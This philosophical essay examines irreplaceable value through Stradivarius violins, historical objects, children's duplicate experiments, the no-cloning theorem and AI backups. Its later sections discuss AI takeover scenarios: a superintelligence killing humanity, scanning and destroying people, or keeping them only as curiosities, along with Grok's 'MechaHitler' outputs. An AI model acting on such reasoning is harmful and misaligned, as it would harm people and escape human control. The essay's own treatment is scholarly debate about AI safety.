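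Another response is to restrict the second premise, so that the value of unique things gives people a reason to protect them but no reason to create more uniqueness. Bradford points out that this restriction needs an explanation, since most philosophers accept that there is some reason to make the world better, including many who reject consequentialism (the view that people must always bring about the most good). The explanation cannot be that creating more uniqueness is impossible, because destroying violins is one way to do it.

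The most natural reply is that uniqueness adds very little value. Suppose each violin is worth 100 and being the only one would add 1. Destroying all but one of 650 violins would then lose 64,900 and gain 1. The gain would be a reason to destroy them, but too slight a reason for anyone to be expected to notice.

Bradford thinks this reply fails because it cannot explain the care people would take of the last Stradivarius. Musicians now play these violins and carry them in taxis and aeroplanes. If only one were left, people would go to extraordinary lengths to keep it safe, and Bradford says she would take a bullet for it, though perhaps not for one of several. If the strength of the reason to protect a thing depends on its value, an increase from 100 to 101 cannot explain this difference. A much larger bonus for being the only one could, but it would also strengthen the reason to destroy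 the others. This problem is greatest when two violins remain, because smashing one would increase the total value if the bonus were more than 100.

The argument leaves room for a related view, that the number of violins affects how much the world loses with each one but doesn't make any violin better in itself. Perhaps the first Stradivarius gives the world a sound and an example of craftsmanship that nothing else provides, and the 650th adds only a little more. Losing the last one would then be a disaster, but destroying the others would never improve anything, because every violin adds something to the total. The gentler version of Callicott's rule treats deer in the same way. The view can explain the extraordinary care without recommending any destruction, but it gives up the first premise.

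### Value that nothing can restore

Bradford's own explanation appeals to history. In *Irreplaceable Value* (2024), she imagines that an evil demon destroys the Sistine Chapel without hurting anyone. The greatest living architects then design a new chapel, and the best artists fill it with works even more impressive than Michelangelo's. If only the total amount of value mattered, there would be no reason to be sad about the old chapel, and there would even have been a reason to knock it down to make way for the new one. Pleasure seems to work this way, since someone who skips dessert at lunch can make up for it at dinner, but great works of art do not.

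The difference, according to Bradford, is that some properties can never belong to anything new. Any number of future objects can be red, but Michelangelo is dead, so nothing new can be his work. She calls such properties "unreinstantiable" (unrepeatable). A thing has irreplaceable value when it is valuable because of unrepeatable properties. Several things can share such a property, as Monet's paintings do, so a thing can be irreplaceable without being unique. A penny with a particular set of scratches also has an unrepeatable history, but that history gives it no value, so the penny has no irreplaceable value.

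This explains why people have reason to protect such things but not to make more of them, since nobody can paint another Michelangelo. Living artists can create works that will one day be irreplaceable, but Bradford thinks the reason to create them is the value of art and creative activity, since having more irreplaceable things doesn't in itself make the world better.

Bradford distinguishes the amount of irreplaceable value a thing has from its degree. A Monet painting has a greater amount than one by Thomas Kinkade, a painter of sentimental cottages whose work she considers mediocre, although both are irreplaceable. The degree depends on how many things share the unrepeatable property. She suggests that it is roughly 100/x, where x is the number of such things. If there are 650 violins, the degree is about 0.15 for each. It rises to 50 for each when two are left, and to 100 when only one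 is. A higher degree gives people a stronger reason to protect each violin but adds nothing to the amount of value in the world, so it gives them no reason to destroy some violins to make the others rarer.

This is Callicott's curve, but Bradford avoids his difficulties by applying it to the strength of reasons rather than to value. It still matters which kind one counts. Each Stradivarius is one of about 650, but it is also the only violin with its own history of owners and repairs. If that history is part of what makes it valuable, it is already as unique as it can be. Bradford's examples suggest that the maker determines the relevant kind, but her definition does not settle this.

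Some philosophers test whether something is irreplaceable by asking whether it would be rational to accept a substitute. An Andy Warhol silkscreen seems to fail this test, because a collector whose print burned could reasonably accept a nearly identical one. Bradford replies that although the swap restores the collection, the world still has one fewer Warhol and can never gain another. Matthes (2013) argues in *Engaging with the Past* that many things people value for their history are replaceable. In his view, they matter because they connect people with the past, and there would be no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it.

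Irreplaceable value differs from sacredness because it can be permissible to give up an irreplaceable thing for a greater good, which sacredness would rule out. Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy Kinkade's *Make a Wish Cottage* unless someone eats nothing but thin gruel for the rest of her life. She need not agree, because well-being can outweigh a small amount of irreplaceable value. Bradford thinks some people might reasonably accept the same terms to save Monet's *Water Lilies*.

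### Which histories count

One objection is that the account implies too many basic values. Fred Astaire's tap shoes, a fragment of the *Titanic* and a button from a First World War uniform all seem to have irreplaceable value. If having belonged to Astaire and having been part of the *Titanic* are each basic sources of value, a complete theory of what is good would have to list millions of basic goods.

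Bradford answers by arranging properties in layers. The Terracotta Army, the thousands of clay soldiers from the tomb of China's first emperor, dates from the Qin dynasty, and nothing new can have that property. Dating from the Qin dynasty makes the soldiers antique, and being antique makes them valuable. A chest from the reign of Louis XIV is antique because of a different unrepeatable fact, but it is also valuable because it is antique. The theory therefore needs only a short list of basic goods, such as being antique or showing great talent, even if many different historical facts give objects those properties.

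The layers make the theory tidier but weaken the case for calling the value irreplaceable. As Bradford says, anything becomes antique if one waits long enough. In about 2,200 years, a garden gnome from today will be as old as the clay soldiers are now. If the soldiers were valuable only because they were antique, enough ancient gnomes could make up for their loss. Bradford would presumably say that it matters which facts make a thing antique. But then the particular history must contribute something that being antique does not, and the theory may again need a long list of basic goods.

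A second objection is that everything valuable has some unrepeatable property. Bradford imagines a man, Nathan, enjoying a tangerine and cerise sunset. There may never be another sunset with exactly these colours and clouds. She replies that this is only an unrepeatable combination of repeatable properties. But the clouds also contain particular specks of dust, each with its own path around the planet, and these histories are themselves unrepeatable. If these histories help to make the sunset beautiful, the beauty of every sunset is irreplaceable, and the same goes for nearly everything else.

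Bradford answers that an unrepeatable property must be central to what makes the thing valuable. Different dust would have made the sunset just as beautiful. An early nineteenth-century chair made by the Shakers, an American religious community known for plain furniture, has a patina that comes partly from the dirt of two centuries of household use. New dirt would make the patina fake, so the dirt's history is central to the chair's value. She accepts that some passing experiences also qualify. If Nathan is watching the sunset with a dying friend on their last evening together, the friend's company is central to the value of the experience, and he has reason to savour it and wish it would last.

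Centrality comes in degrees, and Bradford leaves open how central a property must be. The test still excludes the penny and the ordinary sunset. It also doesn't support calling a creature special merely because its exact combination of genes or sequence of experiences will never occur again, since any two mice differ in this way. The unrepeatable fact must explain much of why the creature is valuable.

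### Final value or sentiment?

Bradford assumes that historical objects have final value and asks what sort it is. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that most of the best-known examples have none at all. He was challenging the view, which *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016) describes as widely accepted, that final value can be extrinsic. One of his targets is Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that the pen is now valuable for its own sake, although its work is long over. Tucker replies:

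1. If the pen has final value, it has it because it was useful in bringing about emancipation.
2. Its usefulness was valuable because emancipation was good.
3. So the pen's value depends on the value of something else.
4. A thing has final value only if its value does not depend on the value of something else.

The pen therefore has no final value. Philosophers also define final value as what is fitting to care about for its own sake, or as what contributes directly to the value of the world. Tucker argues that the pen doesn't meet these definitions either, for much the same reason. He also discusses a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales. It would lose its appeal if Diana had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life. Napoleon's hat is another of his examples.

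Tucker thinks all these things have sentimental value, meaning that they can stir people's feelings. This value is relative to particular people, so the dress may have it only for Diana's admirers. He does not think it is trivial, but he accuses his opponents of inferring that a thing is valuable merely because people value it. If valuing a thing for its own sake were enough to give it final value, an object that some people loved and others hated would be both good and bad.

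Tucker's argument is weakest at the fourth premise. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999), which introduced the example of the dress, separates whether a thing is valuable for its own sake from whether its value derives from something else. It mentions the view that a whole can be valuable for its own sake even though all its value comes from its parts. Tucker is willing to make an exception for wholes and parts, but there seem to be others. A firefighter who runs into a burning building is courageous partly because the lives she hopes to save are worth a great risk. Her courage therefore depends on the value of something else, yet people admire it for its own sake, and just as much if she arrives too late. Similarly, emancipation could explain why the pen deserves reverence even if people revere the pen for its own sake.

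Tucker also concedes that his argument may not cover every example. He mentions a forest untouched by humans, whose value doesn't seem to depend on the value of anything else. The Inverted Jenny may be another exception, since its unusualness depends on how ordinary stamps look, not on their value. His objection is therefore stronger against history than against uniqueness, the ground that Bradford rejects.

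If being irreplaceable were only a matter of sentiment, an old man whom nobody loved would be replaceable, and irreplaceability could not justify protecting him. Bradford contrasts a four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator with the Sistine Chapel. The drawing is irreplaceable to the child's parents, and other people have reason to look after it only for the parents' sake, whereas everyone has a reason to preserve the chapel. A person's irreplaceability would have to give everyone a reason to protect her, as the chapel's does, because her claim to protection must not depend on who is fond of her.

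### The copying machine

Young children treat some objects as irreplaceable. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) convinced children that a machine could copy objects, then offered to copy things the children had brought from home. *Does childhood toys carry the same value?* (Thomas, 2018) describes the machine as a conjuror's cabinet made of two boxes. An experimenter put a green block into one box, closed the doors and turned some knobs. After some buzzing, the doors opened to show a green block in each box, because someone had secretly added the second one.

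Glenn (2010), in *Significant Objects Meme (18)*, reports that the first study tested 43 children aged three to six. Twenty-two brought an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy, that they regularly slept with and had owned for at least a third of their lives. The others brought a toy or doll that they merely liked. All the children with ordinary toys let the machine copy their toys, and almost two-thirds then chose to take home the "new" one. Four of the 22 children with attachment objects refused to let the machine copy them, and only five of the other eighteen chose the supposed duplicate. The machine hadn't actually copied anything, so every child went home with the original, and the experimenters showed them how the trick worked.

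Ownership alone cannot explain the result, since the children with ordinary toys owned theirs too. Qualitative uniqueness does not explain it either, because a soft toy can be one of thousands of the same design. The children seem to have cared about which particular object it was, as one would expect on Bradford's account. But the comparison is limited because the researchers couldn't randomly assign which children had attachment objects, and a child who clings to a blanket may be warier of strange machines in general.

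A blanket is also irreplaceable only to its owner. In a second study, Hood and Bloom used objects with no personal connection to the children. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that they told six-year-olds that a metal goblet was special either because it was silver or because it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought the silver goblet and its copy were worth the same, but that the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy. A copy can also be silver, but no goblet made now can have belonged to Elizabeth II.

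In a later experiment reported in Scientific American, the machine appeared to copy a live hamster. Most children believed that the second hamster had the same physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but about half doubted that it had the first one's memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster as Dax, about 70% doubted this. Hood suspects that the name made the hamster seem more human and more unique. These answers show what the children thought the machine could copy, but not whether they thought Dax mattered more than his double.

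Adults vary more than the experiments with children might suggest. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine a machine that made perfect duplicates. They rated an original and its copy on a scale that combined estimated price, how much they would like to own the object, and whether it belonged in a museum. For a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, Americans gave the original an average of 78.5 out of 100 and the copy 28.6. Indians gave 59.9 and 49.1, a difference too small to rule out chance. But both groups rated an original dinosaur bone or moon rock far above a copy.

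The researchers repeated the experiment with 609 people, replacing Kennedy with each respondent's favourite living celebrity. Indian respondents now also valued the original sweater more, but the gap was again larger among Americans. This variation is what one would expect if a celebrity's sweater has the sentimental value that Tucker describes, but it doesn't prove him right, because people in one country may notice a value that people in another overlook. The ratings also depended partly on what respondents thought the objects would sell for.

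### Are persons irreplaceable?

Bradford thinks that persons are irreplaceable but that her account does not fully explain why, for three reasons. First, the irreplaceable value of persons is supposed to be extremely weighty, perhaps beyond measurement, and the same for everyone, while the value of historical objects comes in amounts and degrees. Second, a painting is irreplaceable because of something that merely happened, such as Monet painting it, but persons are supposed to be irreplaceable simply because they are persons. Third, philosophers usually locate a person's value in consciousness and rational autonomy, which are repeatable, since every new person has them. Bradford concludes that persons must have a further kind of irreplaceable value, which she leaves for another time.

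Bradford accepts that many people also have the historical kind of irreplaceable value, but it would be a poor basis for rights. Suppose only one of the Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon is still alive. No one can join those missions now, so on Bradford's account he may have a large amount of value that is irreplaceable to the highest degree. His neighbour, who spent the same years selling carpets, has much less. Historians would have good reason to interview the astronaut first, but if both men had the same injuries, it would be outrageous for an ambulance crew to treat the astronaut first on the same grounds.

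Being a particular individual can't be what makes a person valuable, since every penny is also a particular penny. So we can't restore equality by pointing out that only Anna can be Anna and that the same is equally true of everyone else. Being a particular individual may still explain why nobody can replace Anna once something else has given her value.

Moral status makes every person equally irreplaceable, including the carpet seller and the old man whom nobody loves, because people have duties to each person that they cannot fulfil by benefiting someone else. If Anna dies and an equally happy woman is born, the world may contain as much happiness as before, but nothing has made up for what Anna lost. Since persons are irreplaceable in this sense because they have moral status, using their irreplaceability to justify that status would be circular. It would not set persons apart from other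 animals either. The wild bird beaten to death in DeGrazia and Millum's example is irreplaceable in the same sense, since hatching another bird would do nothing for it.

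## Beings that cannot be copied

A new person who merely resembles Anna does nothing for Anna, but an exact copy with all her memories might seem to help her. Nobody can make such a copy of a human being, whereas anyone with the right files can copy a computer program. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in his February 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that this difference gives human beings a special claim on intelligent machines.

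Aaronson was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, and he wanted to know what would still be special about people if AI could do almost any mental task as well as they can. When he used AI to write poems and make pictures, he never wanted to frame the results, because he knew he could get a thousand others, equally good on average, by refreshing the browser. A human author who publishes a novel has spent years on it that she will not get back, and no reader can rewind her to see what else she might have written.

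He finds a similar contrast in killing, which raises a puzzle for AIs that it doesn't raise for humans. Thousands of servers might hold copies of an AI's code and weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and it is unclear whether a murderer would have to delete them all. Aaronson doubts that whether something is murder could depend on whether a copy survives as a printout in a closet on the other side of the world.

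His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People can copy, rewind and rerun a digital AI as often as they like.
2. Human beings are mortal, and physics may make it impossible to copy them, so each of them gets only one chance.
3. The wishes of beings who get only one chance matter most.
4. AIs should therefore protect such beings, leave them free and defer to them.

Aaronson suggests teaching this to AIs as a kind of religion, at least until researchers find another way to make AI safe. AIs would look for intelligent, creative beings that nobody can cleanly copy or back up. They would not kill these beings, enslave them, or convert them to digital form against their will, and would let these beings make the decisions whenever possible. He denies that this is "meat chauvinism", because such beings would get these privileges for having only one chance, whatever their bodies are made of.

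His second reason is that nobody can refute the hypothesis that unknown quantum states left over from the Big Bang give human beings free will and sentience, but one can refute it for a digital robot. This is weak support, since someone could make an equally irrefutable claim about a thunderstorm.

### The no-cloning theorem

The fact that people die is not enough to support step 2, because future machines might repair ageing cells, or scan a brain and run a thousand duplicates of the person. Aaronson looks for a permanent obstacle in the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum mechanics published in 1982. It states that no machine can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state.

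The proof is short. Quantum mechanics represents the state of a system as a vector of length 1. The inner product of two such vectors measures how much the states overlap. It is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Any two possible states of a closed system keep the same inner product as they evolve.

Now suppose that a machine could copy any state. It starts with an original and a blank, and finishes with two copies of the original. Let ψ and φ be two states it might receive, with inner product x. The inner product for a pair of systems is the product of the inner products for each, and the blank is the same in both cases, so the figures are:

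before copying: x × 1 = x

after copying: x × x = x²

Because the process cannot change the inner product, x must equal x², which is true only if x is 0 or 1. The machine can therefore copy both states only if they are identical or perfectly distinguishable. A horizontally polarised photon and one polarised at 45 degrees have an inner product of about 0.71. Copying would reduce it to 0.5, so no machine can copy both. The machine's own internal state may also change, but that would multiply the 0.5 by a number no larger than 1, so it could not raise the result to 0.71.

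The theorem doesn't prevent copying a computer file, because the 0s and 1s in a file are perfectly distinguishable. It also allows imperfect copies, and someone who knows exactly which state she wants can prepare it as many times as she likes.

Whether the theorem applies to people depends on how accurate a copy of a person must be. Aaronson considers two possibilities, which he first explored in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). If everything that matters about a person is in her neurons and synapses, and the quantum events underneath are only noise, then a sufficiently good scan could capture her identity and the theorem would be irrelevant. But if a new instance of her would have to match her down to the molecules, no machine could produce one and leave her intact. Quantum teleportation could in principle move her brain state to Mars, but only by destroying the original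 on Earth.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson argues that the second possibility would require two physical conditions, which he admits sound like "a tall order". Brains would have to amplify tiny quantum events that nobody could predict or secretly record. Ignorance about these events would also have to stem from ignorance about the early universe, since otherwise someone could copy a brain by monitoring the sources of the events.

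Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, goes further and tries to prove that nobody could copy or repeat any conscious state, because each one has a unique history. He also concludes that no digital computer could be conscious. If he is right, programs' lack of consciousness is a much simpler reason to put people before them, and it has little to do with copying.

A reader of Aaronson's blog argued that if someone can lose a few neurons and remain the same person, a copy with errors no bigger than that should be the same person too. Aaronson replied that a scratched Stradivarius is still valuable even if nobody today can build another. He distinguished changes to one continuing object from errors in a replica built from information about it.

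The distinction is plausible, but it makes the theorem unnecessary. If being the same person means being one continuing object, even a perfect replica is somebody else, just as two identical pennies are still two pennies. After several exchanges of this kind, Aaronson wrote that the hypothesis connecting the theorem with identity was "lying bloodied on the ground", though he did not rule out a rematch. Later in 2024, in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he repeated the broader view that human minds might be special because nobody can clone, predict or rewind them.

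### Would a backup lower your status?

Even if human beings cannot be copied, that may not be why they matter. Suppose a hospital secretly scans the brain of a sleeping patient, Ruth, and stores everything needed to make another Ruth. She goes home with the same plans and the same capacity for pain. If her moral status depended on her being impossible to copy, the scan would have lowered it without changing her, and destroying the scan would restore it.

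The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy put a similar case to Aaronson in the discussion of the podcast. An evil scientist steals a baby, Alice, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one that he has prepared and recorded, and returns her. Alice grows up, marries Bob and has children. Because the scientist knows the state, the no-cloning theorem would not stop him from preparing it again. Kosoy asks whether Bob should stop considering Alice a person if he learns the truth, and whether he should then try to destroy the scientist's records. She was mainly arguing against the idea that consciousness depends on unknown quantum states, but the example is just as awkward for anyone who bases moral status on them.

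Kosoy had already asked Aaronson whether, if brains turned out to be copyable, he would decide that everyone around him was a soulless automaton or revise his philosophy. Aaronson answered that he would change his speculations "without apology". That is a sensible answer, but it implies that people would still matter if someone could copy them, so something other than being impossible to copy must make them matter.

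A backup could still change how much Ruth loses by dying. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person with a humanlike mind who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a new robot body receives her last backup. She has lost five months of memories and will have to retake her knitting course. If the backup had been ten years old, she would have lost far more. If it had dated from when she was five, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death.

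Schwitzgebel then imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either a human couple or Shriya and Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old. He thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans, but leaves open what they should do if the backups are from ten years ago or from childhood. If rescuers always put humans first because humans can't be restored, he writes, this becomes "a source of privilege", and AI persons don't have fully equal rights.

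The humans' priority in this fire need not reflect a higher moral status. They would lose the rest of their lives, while the AI couple would lose seven months, so the humans have the stronger claim, just as a tenant with more to lose may have a stronger claim than a cat. If the fire would kill nobody, but anyone left inside would suffer an hour of agonising burns and then recover, the backups would no longer give the firefighters any reason to help the humans first, because a backup cannot undo pain already felt.

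The example also assumes that the restored Shriya is the same person who jumped out of the plane. If she is a new person with the old Shriya's memories, the old Shriya lost everything in the accident, and the backup doesn't help her, though it may comfort Alaleh. This is a serious problem for Aaronson's argument, because if copying doesn't preserve identity, each copy of a conscious AI would get only one chance, even if people made a million copies. By step 3, each copy's wishes would matter as much as a human being's.

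In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel considers whether death might come in degrees, so that a death is worse the more the person who dies differs from the backup or duplicate that remains. He sees a problem with using difference as the only measure. Two duplicates might live apart for twenty years in nearly identical ways, and the death of one might still be much like an ordinary death, because her spouse loved her in particular and would not be content with someone similar.

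In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One of its concerns about retiring models is that each has "a unique character" that some users value. This is a reason to preserve a model for its users' sake, whether or not the model has moral status. Anthropic also mentions, as its most speculative concern, that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. That concern would apply equally to a model with thousands of exact copies.

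### Scarcity or loss?

"One chance" can suggest either that a being is scarce or that it has a lot to lose. Aaronson appeals to scarcity when he discusses art, since a picture seems less special when anyone can generate a thousand others. Applied to people, this would mean that there is only one Ruth and nobody can make a second. But the same may be true of a mouse, if nobody can copy it perfectly. Having one life to lose doesn't depend on scarcity, because each person would still have only one if the human population doubled.

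Judging by scarcity can lead to a different rescue than judging by loss. Suppose a man with an hour to live is trapped in a burning building with Shriya, whose last backup is ten years old. If scarcity is what matters, firefighters should help the man first, because nobody can copy him. But he would lose an hour of life, while Shriya would lose ten years of memories and friendships. If loss matters most, and restoring her from the backup would preserve her identity, they should probably help her first.

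Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza showed in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that the appeal to loss can favour machines. They were answering the objection that AIs deserve less concern because their lives are not fragile and unique. Their main reply was that it should be possible to create AIs whose lives are as fragile and unique as human lives.

Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that duplication could matter in some cases. If one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, this seems less tragic than the death of a being that never split. But they also imagine an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left to live and an artificial twin with a thousand. The twin is like her in every other relevant way, and they think its death would arguably be worse. An AI that gave priority to whoever had the most to lose would save the twin.

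Special moral status based on scarcity could also extend to machines. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, has suggested that until AI is safe, people should build powerful AIs only on noisy analog hardware, which would make it harder for a dangerous AI to copy itself. Such a one-off machine could qualify for protection under Aaronson's proposal. Aaronson writes that an intelligence running on analog hardware like a brain seems hard to back up "and therefore unwise to destroy".

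Aaronson does not extend this to a digital AI that gets some of its input from an unpredictable lava lamp, because unplugging the lamp would leave basically the same intelligence, which people could copy. He requires that the intelligence and the uncopyable physics be hard to separate. This requirement also excludes bacteria, which one reader thought would otherwise have the same value as human beings.

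Once intelligence is also required, it is less clear what being impossible to copy adds. Two AIs could have the same intelligence, hopes and capacity for pain even if one were digital and the other analog. An hour of agony would be equally bad for both. Their different circuits might affect how easily someone could restore them after an accident, but that is again an argument about loss.

It would also allow beings to change their own rank. Another reader, JaredS, imagined an AI that rebuilds itself in space from programmable optical parts and exposes them to the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Within seconds, nobody can copy its state. Ten thousand similar machines do the same. On Aaronson's view, they would then have a claim to the deference he wants AIs to show humans. A woman who chose to move her mind onto a digital computer would lose that claim, even if she thought and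 felt exactly as before.

### Keeping humans because they are interesting

Aaronson admits that human specialness of this kind is "no defense" against an AI that doesn't care about it and wants to murder everyone. He isn't sure his proposed religion would help make AI safe. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, hopes that a curious AI would have its own reason to keep people alive. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity.

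Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. If it killed everyone, it could add only slightly to its stock of identical robots, and it would lose the information associated with humanity. Patel replied that even if people are more interesting than rocks, they may not be more interesting than what an AI could make in their place. It could create a million different varieties of robot instead of identical ones.

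Patel also observed that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to create protected areas for them. Living in a protected area is better than extinction, but it offers far less freedom and deference than Aaronson wants for humans. Musk doubts that humans could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

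The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk seems content as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent, whether or not humans survive. Musk told Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". But his argument still makes human survival depend on how much humans add to the variety of minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, respond to this kind of hope in the book's online supplement. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity. A chess program can win without feeling a drive to win, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without finding anything fascinating. If it did value fascination, it could probably build minds it found more fascinating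 than human ones, using the matter and energy that people need.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Musk's plan with an argument by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love human beings because they are good at simplifying things. Even if people provide something an AI wants, something else may provide more of it. Musk's point about identical robots has some force if an AI values each kind of thing less as it acquires more of it, because a few people might then be worth more to it than a few extra robots. But such an AI would have little reason to keep eight billion people.

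They also doubt that engineers could give an AI exactly the values they intend. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after receiving instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. A chatbot's failure is only limited evidence about a superintelligence, but it also bears on Aaronson's proposal to teach AIs his religion through similar written instructions and training on human feedback.

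An AI that found people fascinating might still treat them terribly. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in happy people after studying them, as scientists did with colonies of contented rats. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporize the originals and learn what it wanted from simulations. If Aaronson is right about quantum detail, the scans could not be perfect, but Alexander expects most of the simulations to be crude anyway.

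Valuing people as historical relics would be no safer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own past might preserve human brains in amber, or keep a digital record of how people's atoms were once arranged. Because it valued people only as a source of information, it would then have what it wanted from them and would owe the people themselves nothing.

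## Rarity on the scale of the universe

Musk compared humanity with the other planets and moons of the solar system, and some writers extend the comparison to the whole universe. Human beings are common on Earth, but most of space is empty, and every known living thing comes from a single planet. If rarity can make anything special, life seems a good candidate.

### A grain of sand in the Gobi Desert

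The physicist and novelist Alan Lightman doesn't think inhabited planets are rare (*Is Life Special Just Because It's Rare?*, 2015). Results from NASA's Kepler telescope suggest that about a tenth of all stars have a planet at the right distance for liquid water. Our galaxy alone has about 100 billion stars, so Lightman expects many of these planets to have life, and he would be astonished if none of it were intelligent.

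He thinks life is rare compared with matter as a whole. He estimates that only about a billionth of a billionth of the matter in the universe is alive, even if every habitable planet has life and life makes up the same fraction of each as it does of Earth. If the Gobi Desert represented all matter, living matter would be one grain of sand.

Lightman offers this thought as a replacement for vitalism, the belief that living things contain a non-material essence. Nineteenth-century scientists gave people reasons to doubt it. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler used non-living chemicals to make urea, which people had thought only living bodies could produce. Max Rubner later showed that the energy people use equals the energy in their food, so the body had no hidden source of energy. Lightman thinks people who accept that they are made entirely of atoms can still regard themselves as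 "special material", because so few atoms ever come together in this way.

If living matter is special because it makes up a tiny share of all matter, then marmalade is even more special, since the universe almost certainly contains far less of it. This measure also gives human beings no advantage over grass or bacteria, which are living matter too. And it depends on how much lifeless matter exists. If half the lifeless matter in the universe vanished, living matter's share would double, but nobody would think that living things had become half as special.

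Lightman also calls it a privilege to be made of these few atoms, because it is so improbable that anyone is alive. But a privilege is something a person might have missed, and nobody existed beforehand who could have become lifeless matter instead.

Lightman has to say what is good about life to set it apart from marmalade, and his answer is mostly about consciousness. He argues that without minds, nothing would be beautiful and the universe would have no meaning. But nobody would exist to miss that meaning, and Lightman admits to "a certain amount of circularity" because meaning may be relevant only where there are minds.

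The circularity does not necessarily defeat the argument, since pain also exists only in minds and is still bad. But if consciousness is what makes life valuable, the amount of lifeless matter seems irrelevant. Even if a tenth of all matter were conscious, each conscious being would suffer as much and find waterfalls as beautiful as it does now.

### Value and significance

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane gives the emptiness of the universe a more precise role. He responds to the common feeling that human beings can't matter because the universe is so vast. He argues that size by itself makes no difference to intrinsic value, so a person's pain is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. But he thinks the feeling makes sense as a worry about significance, which is different from value.

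A thing is significant if it has, or brings about, enough value to make a difference and so deserve attention. How much attention it deserves depends on what else is being considered. Someone who has just witnessed a tragedy should not fret about a stain on his suit. The stain is as bad as it would be on any other day, but it is insignificant beside the tragedy. An incident that fills several pages of a local newspaper may get one footnote in a history of the county and no mention in a history of England. A thing's cosmic significance is the attention it deserves when one considers literally everything.

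Many people assume that on this scale human beings would disappear. Kahane replies that they would disappear only if there were a great deal else to care about. A sufferer who lies among row after row of others may be lost in the crowd, but a lone sufferer matters as much in a vast empty hall as in a closet. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Human beings and other sentient creatures on Earth have value.
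2. Lifeless things have no value for their own sake, or none that can compare with the value of sentient creatures.
3. There is no life anywhere else.
4. When one considers everything, the attention a thing deserves depends on how its value compares with the value of everything else.

It follows that life on Earth has immense cosmic significance. Kahane doesn't claim that the third premise is true, so he concludes only that life on Earth has this significance if it is alone.

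Kahane supports the first premise by noting that hardly anyone sincerely denies that the agony and death of innocent people and animals matter. This is enough to make life on Earth significant, but not human beings in particular, who share the planet with billions of other sentient animals. To single out human beings, he adds that intelligence gives them a distinctive and superior kind of value, or at least a greater capacity for well-being. Most philosophers would agree, but this claim has nothing to do with rarity. The emptiness of space cannot explain why a woman matters more than her dog, because both live on the same inhabited planet.

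The second premise is more controversial. Some people think the Grand Canyon would be valuable even if nobody ever saw it. If so, the great canyons of Mars are valuable too, along with perhaps trillions of others on undiscovered planets. Even if each had very little value, together they might outweigh everything on Earth. Kahane finds this conclusion absurd and suggests two ways to avoid it. The first is that scenery has value only as something for a mind to contemplate. The second is that its value is of such a low kind that no amount of it could equal the value of sentient beings. The second answer is hard to accept if canyons have any value at all, because it seems to imply that it would be better to lose every canyon in the universe than one mouse. The first is simpler and serves his argument just as well.

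### The antique statue

Kahane argues that being alone would increase humanity's value as well as its significance. The remains of a shattered antique statue are more valuable if few others like it exist, and more valuable still if there are none. In the same way, he thinks, humans would be more valuable if there were no other intelligent life, especially in a very large, very empty universe.

This applies the amplifier thesis to a whole planet. The thesis is again more plausible for statues than for beings with a point of view, and it faces Bradford's objection about destroying life on a second planet.

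Bradford's objection does not affect the argument about significance. Suppose there are a thousand civilizations, including ours, each with a value of 100. Humanity then has 0.1% of the total value of 100,000. If it destroyed the other 999, its share would rise to 100%, but the total would fall to 100. Kahane never says that having a large share is good in itself, so he can say the destruction would only do harm. He therefore doesn't need the comparison with the statue, and his case is stronger without it.

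Significance, however, differs from moral status. Kahane remarks that in a universe with no other consciousness, even "a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious". A lone snail might then have all the value in the universe, and a god who came across it should perhaps give it undivided attention. But the snail would have the same simple interests as a snail in a garden, and would benefit no more from fairness or deference to its wishes.

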